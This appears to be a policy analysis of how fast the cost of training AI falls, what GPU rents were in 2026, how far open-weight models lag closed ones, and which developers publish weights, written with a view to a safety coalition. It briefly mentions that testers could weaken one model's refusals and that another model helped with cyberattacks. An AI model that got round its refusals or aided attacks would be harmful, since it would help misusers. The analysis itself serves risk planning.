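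They think data quality may matter less in large models, which have room to store poor material along with good. A large model also needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages many times. Forethought mentions a paper with a similar result, in which filtering helped at small amounts of compute but eventually became harmful as compute increased. A newcomer with a small budget would therefore benefit more than the leaders from carefully chosen text, much of which is free to download. Better data may partly make up for the newcomer's disadvantage in methods.

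Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain, and that much of it comes from better data. Ho finds this persuasive. Developers now process web text heavily, generate more text with other models and spend billions of dollars on data, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. He adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than methods that need larger runs. However, some of the data companies pay for is private, so newcomers can't obtain it as easily as they can download a public collection.

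OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The sceptical essay suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8, though these figures are guesses. Excluding cheaper hardware, the remaining gains multiply to a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 a year, and better data contributes the most.

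Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can save much more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Estimates of catch-up progress usually count only the compute for the smaller model and leave out the compute used to train the larger one. This exaggerates how much the science has advanced, but it is the right way to count for a newcomer, who doesn't pay for the larger model. Distillation doesn't by itself take a developer beyond the best existing models, but it can still help a developer match an older one.

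A coalition could make distillation easier by publishing its models, because anyone could then generate unlimited text from them. If the members filter hazardous material out of their training data, a newcomer could copy much of their models' general ability but would still have to get the dangerous knowledge elsewhere. Ordinary web text may supply that knowledge, because the newcomer has no reason to filter it out. Distillation would therefore probably shorten the coverage period less for dangerous biology than for programming, where useful and harmful skills are much the same.

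Many newer models also reach high scores by reasoning at length before they answer, which shifts some of the cost from training to use. Critics of the high estimates say that this makes newer models look cheaper than they are. The added cost of use may not deter misusers, however. In one experiment with language models, a working software exploit cost about $24 in computing, and a tenfold increase would not stop many criminals.

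### A range of estimates

The lowest figures come from experiments that leave out post-training and distillation, and the highest come from benchmark scores that targeted training can inflate. The most suitable figure for a coalition probably lies between them, because a newcomer can use distillation and a misuser needs real ability. For planning, a fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year seems reasonable, though neither 2 nor 20 would be very surprising. The table converts each estimate into a halving time for the compute needed.

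| Estimate | Method | Period | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | Compute needed to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 15 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | Statistical model, no distilled models | Models up to 2025 | 6 | 4.6 months |
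| *The Price of Progress* | Price of using open models, without hardware gains | Up to 2025 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score | 2023–2025 | 16 | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score | 2023–2025 | 57 | 2.1 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, extrapolated to large runs | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Forethought | The same experiments, at a constant 10^18 FLOP | 2017–2025 | 1.9 | 13 months |
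| Patel and Han | Retraining with new recipes and data, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 18 months |
| Scher, forecast | Judgement | The year from late 2025 | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.8 months |
| Ho, best guess for Epoch AI | Judgement, all training compute | As of 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |

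## What it costs a newcomer to train a comparable model

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, a newcomer's compute bill should fall even faster, because chips also deliver more operations per dollar each year. In 2026 the bill fell more slowly than that because AI chips became more expensive to rent. The final training run is also only part of the expense, and some of the other expenses don't fall when training gets cheaper.

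### What buyers pay for chips

Developers train most models on graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI found that the number of operations per second a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years for GPUs in general and about every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning, which is growth by a factor of about 1.3 and 1.4 a year, respectively.

Progress has recently been faster. In another analysis, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It hardly rose until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 dominated sales, and then grew by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A newcomer's costs could therefore stay flat for a year and then drop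 suddenly.

The choice between these hardware rates makes little difference to a coalition. If catch-up progress is a factor of 3 per year, using a hardware factor of 1.5 per year instead of 1.3 shortens the wait for a twentyfold fall in cost from 2.2 years to 2.0.

A more important limitation is that these figures are purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such figures leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, a price newcomers can't get. This makes Google's TPU v6e appear to offer almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

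### What a newcomer pays in rent

A company that needs a thousand GPUs for two months will usually rent them. The rent depends on demand for the same chips, so it can rise even while better chips come out.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The research firm surveys more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers each month and takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It checks the answers against real transactions, including a few it arranged itself. It prefers contract prices to advertised ones because companies negotiate most rentals privately, for six months or longer. SemiAnalysis knows this market well but isn't neutral, since it sells pricing data and helps AI companies find GPUs.

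The increase reversed a long decline. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the rent at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023. Measured from the middle of that range, the rent fell by a factor of about 1.26 a year until October 2025, close to the long-term trend in hardware. By March 2026 the rent had returned to its level in the second quarter of 2024.

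SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to demand for AI coding tools and open models. A shortage of memory chips also pushed up the price of servers, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

Availability may have been a worse problem for newcomers than price. By early 2026, every type of GPU that customers can rent by the hour without a contract had sold out. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before about August or September. The largest AI companies had signed four- or five-year contracts for clusters of tens of thousands of chips and were also renewing their older rentals, so few chips came back onto the market.

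### How far higher rents offset better methods

Suppose a training run costs $10 million today. The table gives the cost of reaching the same capability a year later, depending on catch-up progress and how the price of compute changes.

| Price of compute over the year | Cost if catch-up progress is 3 | Cost if catch-up progress is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of 1.3 | $2.6 million | $0.8 million |
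| Stays the same | $3.3 million | $1.0 million |
| Rises by 38% | $4.6 million | $1.4 million |

A 38% price rise therefore cancels about three and a half months of algorithmic progress if that progress cuts costs by a factor of 3 each year, and less than two months if it cuts them by a factor of 10. To keep the cost of training from falling, rents would have to triple every year in the slower case and rise tenfold in the faster one.

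The actual increase in chip prices took only about five months. In that time, catch-up progress of a factor of 3 a year would have cut the compute needed by 37%, so the cost of a given capability would still have fallen by about 13%. At a factor of 10 a year, it would have fallen by 47%. Expensive chips can give a coalition some extra months, but so far they have not stopped the cost of a given capability from falling.

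### Where rents stood at the end of 2026

Later figures differ, partly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis' one-year range rose slightly to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026. Its broader index, which gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, barely moved while one-year contract prices rose 38%.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, collected posted prices from dozens of providers and found an even higher median for H100s rented without a commitment. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a quote of 14.58 yuan (about $2) an hour on a five-year commitment.

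| H100 price | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |
| Transactions, EconoTimes | October 2026 | 2.74 |
| Advertised prices, EconoTimes | October 2026 | 3.53 |
| Posted prices with a commitment, Sarı | November 2026 | 3.26 |
| Posted prices without a commitment, Sarı | November 2026 | 3.92 |

Most of the evidence still suggests that rents rose over the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the firm Ornn in which H100 rents were 35% higher in October than in January. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate. That figure is a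 maximum, so many customers may have paid much less, and Nvidia benefits when people believe that old chips keep their value.

By the end of the year, there were some signs that chip rental prices were starting to fall. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the price of a B300, one of the newer Blackwell chips, fell by 7% in November to $7.19 an hour, though it had been $4.55 a year earlier. The United States had just announced restrictions on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, and Asian providers were looking for American customers instead. The policy could therefore raise costs for newcomers in China and lower them elsewhere. In December, UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* relayed reports that some AI companies were reselling rented computing capacity they no longer needed, and that the price of multi-year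 contracts had fallen sharply. The main rental indexes, however, were still fairly steady.

Newer chips can be cheaper per operation even though they cost more to rent. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In Sarı's data, renting a B300 cost about 1.5 times as much as renting an H100 for customers who made a commitment, but about 2.4 times as much for those who didn't. A newcomer that can't commit therefore misses much of the benefit of better hardware.

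A training run on 1,024 H100s for 56 days takes about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $3.2 million at $2.35 an hour. However, a newcomer may have to rent the cluster for a full year, which costs $21 million. Providers typically ask for a quarter of the money in advance, so the newcomer needs over $5 million before it starts. It can use the remaining ten months for experiments or sublet the chips.

### What developers have reported spending

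The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known figure, $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nearly all of those hours went on pre-training with 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek owned the chips, so the figure is an estimate of what someone else would have paid, and the company said it excluded earlier research and experiments.

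Other developers have published enough information for similar estimates. The figures in the table use $2 an hour unless the developer gave its own total.

| Model | Compute reported | Cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2.788 million H800-hours | $5.6 million | Earlier research, experiments, staff and data |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 147,000 H800-hours | $0.3 million | All of the above, and the training of DeepSeek-V3, on which it is built |
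| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 2.1 million H100-hours | $4.2 million | Experiments, staff, data and OpenAI's research on earlier models |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | About 6 million GH200-hours | $12 million | Experiments, staff, a smaller sister model and the building of the supercomputer |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, November 2025 | 1,024 H100s for 56 days | $2.75 million | Earlier experiments, staff and data preparation |
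| Trinity Large, January 2026 | 2,048 B300s for 33 days | $20 million for the whole programme | Any breakdown between this model and three smaller ones |

Higher GPU rental prices don't change these figures much. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $7.6 million to train instead of $5.6 million, and gpt-oss-120b would have cost $5.8 million instead of $4.2 million.

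Apertus and Olmo are unusually well documented because their developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights. A group of Swiss public institutions trained Apertus on Alps, a national supercomputer, so they didn't pay commercial rates to rent chips. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, makes Olmo.

Spending on compute is a poor guide to how capable a model will be, so a newcomer that spends as much as DeepSeek may still train a weaker model. Apertus 70B took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, but it does clearly worse on standard tests of knowledge. Part of the difference reflects the purpose of Apertus, whose Swiss team covered more than a thousand languages and left out websites whose owners had objected. DeepSeek-V3 also had a more efficient mixture-of-experts design.

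### From one run to a whole programme

Before a long training run, developers test their choices of data, design and settings on smaller models. Some of these tests fail, and so do some of the long runs.

Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of what it took to train SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, and experiments and debugging took another 161,280. After training on a trillion tokens, the team noticed that the model was underperforming. They traced this to an error in how they had set the random starting values on different chips and had to start again.

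Morrison and colleagues (2025) found a similar proportion in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. Development work on a series of Ai2 models had about half the environmental impact of the final training. Both cases suggest that a small developer's total compute bill is about one and a half times the cost of its final run.

The figure for OpenAI was closer to ten times in 2024, according to Denain and Wu's estimate of the company's research spending. OpenAI was working on many products at once and looking for methods nobody had tried. A newcomer that only wants to match an existing model can skip most of this work, because it already knows the result is possible and often roughly how to get it.

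*DeepSeek Debates*, an outside estimate published in January 2025, put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Many critics used such figures to argue that the $5.6 million cited for its training run was misleading. The $5.6 million was a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the run, but it didn't include the cost of building a company able to do it.

Arcee AI's Trinity Large is probably the most useful example for a coalition. Arcee, an American start-up with about 30 employees, said it trained four models in six months for $20 million, including compute, salaries, data and storage. At the late-2025 B300 price reported in The Business Times, the pre-training run for the largest model would have cost about $7.4 million, though Arcee may have paid less. On this evidence, a small company's whole programme costs about three times as much as its largest run, or a bit more,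 but Arcee's total is hard to check.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* broke down the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost, counting the company shares they received, and energy accounted for only 2% to 6%.

Data can be costly too. Web text is free to download, and companies such as DatologyAI, which prepared Trinity Large's training data, will select and rewrite text for a fee. Data for the later stages of training is harder to get. Reinforcement learning needs environments where the model can practise, such as a copy of a software project with tests that check whether the model's changes work. Someone has to build each environment, write the tasks and make sure the model can't earn the reward by cheating. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion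 on environments in the following year.

A newcomer can do without most of these if it only wants to match a model's usefulness for one kind of misuse. Environments for office work, for instance, would barely help an attacker interested in pathogens. But a newcomer that wants customers has to spend money on the tasks they care about, and some of this work, especially in programming, would also make the model more useful to criminals.

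### How long it took others to match GPT-3

A lack of hardware and skilled staff can significantly delay an organisation even when it knows what it wants to build. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier studied attempts to match GPT-3. He concluded that limited access to compute had held other developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise in machine learning and engineering.

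OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, but Meta didn't release OPT-175B, a model of the same size whose weights researchers could obtain, until two years later. Meta had plenty of money and many experts, but training still took about two months on 992 GPUs, and hardware faults forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. They also had to adjust the settings when training became unstable. They published their logbook, so later teams could see what had gone wrong.

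In July 2022, the BigScience project released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. More than a thousand researchers took part in the project, which trained the model on a French public supercomputer using a compute grant worth about €3 million.

Newcomers now have much better instructions and software than either team had, although they must compete for experienced people with companies that can pay far more. Two years is therefore too pessimistic a forecast for matching a known model, but even Meta needed time as well as money.

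### What lowers the bill

Published methods save newcomers the cost of finding out what works. DeepSeek described the design of V3 in detail, and Moonshot AI used a very similar one for Kimi K2 about seven months later. Ai2 and Hugging Face go further and publish code, data and accounts of failed experiments.

A newcomer can save much more by starting from another developer's open weights. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example. Turning the existing V3 model into R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, cost about $294,000. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, built INTELLECT-3 on a base model from Z.ai, using 512 H200 chips for about two months.

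How much a newcomer saves by building on an existing model depends on how much more training that model needs. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 in 2026. Lee Robinson of Cursor said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the finished model's compute, so Cursor had to provide most of it despite starting with excellent weights. But Cursor wanted a leading product for programmers, and a developer content to match older models could have stopped training earlier.

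As with distillation, a newcomer that builds on a coalition member's weights would still have to supply any dangerous biology knowledge the member had filtered out. If it starts from an older unprotected model instead, it may only need to add reasoning ability, because the knowledge is already there.

Distillation can be cheaper still. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions and collected a Google model's reasoning and answers to them. They then fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba on the results for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven GPU-hours, or less than $30 even at Sarı's price without a commitment. The new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The figure excludes the cost of training Alibaba's model, which already had almost all of the ability, and the work of picking the 1,000 questions from a pool of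 59,000.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of using models fell in 2026 while the rent for chips rose. According to Observer, Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% between May and November. Lower token prices make distillation cheaper. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. If each example took 10,000 tokens at $2 per million, generating them all would cost $16,000, and a 60% price cut would reduce that to $6,400. Even $16,000 is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model from scratch.

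Newcomers with access to public supercomputers avoid most of the cost of renting computing power, though taxpayers still pay for the machines. The Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, has access to over 20 million GPU-hours a year on the Alps supercomputer. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million in 2025 to build open models for science. Public funders can attach conditions to their support. A government that favoured built-in safeguards, for example, could require them in exchange for supercomputer time, which a commercial cloud company has much less reason to do.

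A newcomer that can find several small clusters but no large one can also spread training over several sites. Chips usually share their results after every step, so they need very fast connections. For INTELLECT-1 in 2024, Prime Intellect had each site train its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the sites combined their changes. The company also compressed what the sites sent, and together these measures cut the data exchanged by a factor of 400.

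INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. This took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Spreading training across distant machines doesn't reduce the number of operations, and managing unreliable machines adds work, so the method mainly helps developers deal with shortages and with rules about large clusters. It wouldn't have helped much in early 2026, when even small clusters were hard to find.

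### What now limits entry

Compute for the final training run is no longer the main obstacle to matching what frontier models could do about two years ago. Several developers have trained useful open models with $3 million to $12 million of compute, which many start-ups, universities and governments could fund. Far fewer have a team that has trained a large model before, good data for the later stages of training, and guaranteed access to a thousand or more GPUs for several months. Apertus was trained with more compute than DeepSeek-V3 but performed much worse, which suggests that skill and data now matter more than money at this level. Compute still limits newcomers close to the frontier, where they must run many large experiments and compete for chips with companies that spend billions.

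Existing open weights weaken both limits. If a base model with enough knowledge is already available without safeguards, a small team may need only a few hundred thousand dollars of compute to make it much more capable.

For newcomers that start from scratch, total costs will probably fall more slowly than the cost of compute. If a programme costs $20 million, including $7 million for its largest run, making that run ten times cheaper while everything else stays the same reduces the total to $13.7 million. Some of the other $13 million is for compute used in experiments, which would get cheaper too, but more efficient training doesn't lower engineers' salaries.

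## How many developers release comparable open models, and what they have promised

Despite these obstacles, at least ten developers had released open-weight models at or above GPT-4's original level by February 2026. A coalition covering that level would have needed all of them. Only five developers are known to have released open-weight models that match one of the best models of early 2025, although another five had closed models that good. So a coalition has to consider both what developers can afford to train and what they choose to publish.

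### How long open models take to catch up

A coalition can use the open-weight lag to estimate roughly when the first open release at a new level will arrive. Several groups measure this lag, and most of their recent results fall between two and seven months.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues did. On this index, the best open models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones since January 2026. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to score that high, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was released five months earlier, on 18 November. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found an average gap of three months and about 7 points.

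The scores are rather uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range the model would have been more than eight months behind, and at the top it would have been ahead of every closed model then on sale. The lag is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the intervals for closed models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that open and closed models share much of the error.

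Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on data from METR, a research non-profit. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. In 4.4 months, the length for closed models therefore grows by a factor of

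2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open model can do tasks of just under seven hours. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead. That seems unlikely while open developers learn so much from closed models, so I trust the lag more than the trends. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. It also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

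The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber capabilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly overstate the lag.

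The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score and the release of its weights. The scores come from an index that, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have taken different tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December.

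| Measurement | What it covers | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General benchmarks | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | Cyber only | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Cyber only | Almost 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | General benchmarks | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | General benchmarks | 177 days |

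All of these lags start from the date the public could first use a closed model. Companies often have a model for some time before they release it, so open models are further behind what those companies can do in private.

An average can also hide large swings. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). At the start of each era, a closed developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of benchmarks for each era and found that the time open developers took to match the era's first closed model halved from one era to the next.

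For a coalition, this means the gap may be unusually long just after a new kind of capability appears, when people most need time to prepare. But if catching up takes half as long each time, the next such gap will be shorter than the last. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and deciding where an era begins involves some judgement.

### Why equal scores need not mean equal danger

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example of a model whose overall score is a poor guide to how much it would help a misuser. According to Tom's Hardware, it scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' main index in July 2026, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5. AISI and its American counterpart then tested how well K3 could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

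The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. In September, three US security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. Mozilla describes this claim as "asserted, and unshown". If the claim is true, it could partly explain K3's weakness, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about tasks the other model refuses to do. Safeguards in closed models might then slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones, though they would not stop general ability from spreading.

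That protection may not last. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released weeks after K3's weights, nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests on Chrome. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but developers can clearly make fast progress on a particular skill when they work on it.

The lag also varies between harmless skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. On the general index used in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, about half its lag in AISI's simulated networks. As with estimates of catch-up progress, training for popular benchmarks probably makes the general lag look too short.

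None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Open models would do the same within months if the general lag applied. It may not apply to hazardous biology, because a model's knowledge of that subject depends partly on what its developer leaves out of the training data, and developers differ much more in this than in how they teach models programming.

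Someone who wants to misuse a model also needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3's weights take about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 chips. The best open model that fits on a single server is about 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one graphics card is 23 points below. For someone with one graphics card, the lag is therefore much longer than four months. A misuser can instead rent access to K3 from a cloud company, but the company could monitor their requests and cut off their access.

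### Counting developers at a fixed level

Epoch AI's index records the developer, the release date and whether the weights are open for models released up to May 2026, so it can be used to count the developers that have reached a given level. The table shows when the first, third, fifth and tenth developers released an open-weight model that scored at least as high as GPT-4 (March 2023) or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

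| Developer to reach the level with open weights | GPT-4 (score 126.0) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (score 142.0) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Meta, July 2024 | DeepSeek, May 2025 |
| Third | Alibaba, September 2024 | Moonshot, November 2025 |
| Fifth | DeepSeek, December 2024 | MiniMax, February 2026 |
| Tenth | MiniMax, February 2026 | None by May 2026 |

Meta released the first open-weight model at GPT-4's level, Llama 3.1 405B, on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate benchmark, also found that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. The French company Mistral released a second such model, Mistral Large 2, one day after Meta's. Mistral's licence prohibited commercial use, but that would hardly have deterred a criminal. If Meta had built in excellent safeguards and Mistral had not, Meta's would have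 protected the public only until Mistral's release the next day.

Llama 3.1 405B also shows why the lag is a poor measure of how long open models take to reach a fixed level. Raschka puts the model only 71 days behind, because it matched a closed model from that May. But because open developers had skipped the intermediate steps, it was also the first open model at a level OpenAI had reached well over a year earlier.

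DeepSeek released the first open model at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level after only three months, and Alibaba followed 58 days later. The third developer came more than five months after DeepSeek and the fifth more than eight months after, compared with two and five months at GPT-4's level. The slower pace could mean that fewer developers can now keep up, that some can but prefer to keep their best models closed, or that Epoch AI has not scored all the models that qualify.

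Missing scores are a serious problem because the true dates may be earlier than those in the table, though they are unlikely to be much later. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and M2.1 in December, but its first model with a score is M2.5, from February 2026. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and Google's Gemma 4 have no scores either. The data also list xAI's Grok 2 as closed, although xAI published weights for it in August 2025. If those weights are for the version that Epoch AI tested, xAI was the ninth developer at GPT-4's level and Z.ai became the tenth in September 2025.

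Small errors in the scores can also change the dates. DeepSeek's updated R1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by less than 0.2 points. If R1 had scored slightly lower, Alibaba would have been first, in July 2025, though the third and fifth dates would not have changed. Some of the GPT-4 dates depend on which version is the standard. OpenAI's June 2023 version scored only 121.8, and using it moves the first date to April 2024 and the fifth to July 2024 but leaves the tenth unchanged.

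The ten developers at GPT-4's level were Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot, OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Some needed far less compute than the first. Microsoft's Phi-4, released less than five months after Llama 3.1 405B, scored higher with about a fortieth of the training compute. This fits the access effect, although a small model trained on carefully chosen material may be weaker outside the benchmarks.

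All five developers known to have matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with open weights are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Xiaomi was almost certainly the sixth. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 in April, and Kimi K2.6 scores almost ten points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. Amazon brought the total to at least seven in December with Ergo, which matched a much newer Claude model. Google, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines have also released recent open models. If three of them had passed this level, ten developers would have done so within two years of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

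### Developers that could publish but don't

By May 2026, ten developers had a scored model at or above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level. Five of them, all Chinese, had each published the weights of such a model. The other five, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, had reached that level only with closed models, as far as the scores show. Falling training costs can increase the number of developers releasing open models at this level, but so can a decision by one of the American companies to publish its weights, which it could do immediately and at no cost.

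Meta was the most important open-weight developer in 2023 and 2024 and published Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it released its next major model, Muse Spark, without the weights. It then released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August 2026, which fits with Mozilla saying that a major American laboratory returned to open weights between its July and September 2026 editions.

OpenAI stopped for longer, releasing no open-weight language models between the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. Amazon sold its Nova models only as a service before it published Ergo. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Yi-34B in 2023 but then kept its stronger Yi-Lightning closed.

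Some developers release some models openly and keep others closed. Alibaba is one of the most prolific open-weight developers, but it offers its largest Qwen models, the Max series, only through its own servers. Google similarly releases the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Such a company could join a coalition without losing much revenue, since it makes most of its money from models the agreement would not cover.

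Developers have commercial reasons to close their best models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. But the Linux Foundation found that developers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell the same model. For example, Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek sells one of its models for $0.28 per million tokens, while a competitor sells the same model for $0.18.

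Open releases bring other benefits, such as a reputation among programmers and access to markets where customers do not trust foreign servers. For a company behind the frontier, these may be worth more than the lost sales. If it later takes the lead, it has more to lose by publishing. Newcomers are therefore more likely to publish than established leaders. This is bad for a coalition, because newcomers are also the hardest to find and recruit in advance.

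Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised the weights for later that month. A delay of a few weeks adds little to a coverage period, but it lets outsiders test a model before its release becomes irreversible.

### The leading developers in late 2026

The table lists the developers that a coalition would probably approach first. The models are recent, and several of the companies have since released smaller ones. "Unknown" means that evidence is missing, so the model may still have safeguards.

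| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Safeguards reported | Shared commitments known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Unknown; its predecessor K3 helped with cyberattacks | Unknown |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Refusals, which testers could weaken | Seoul, China |
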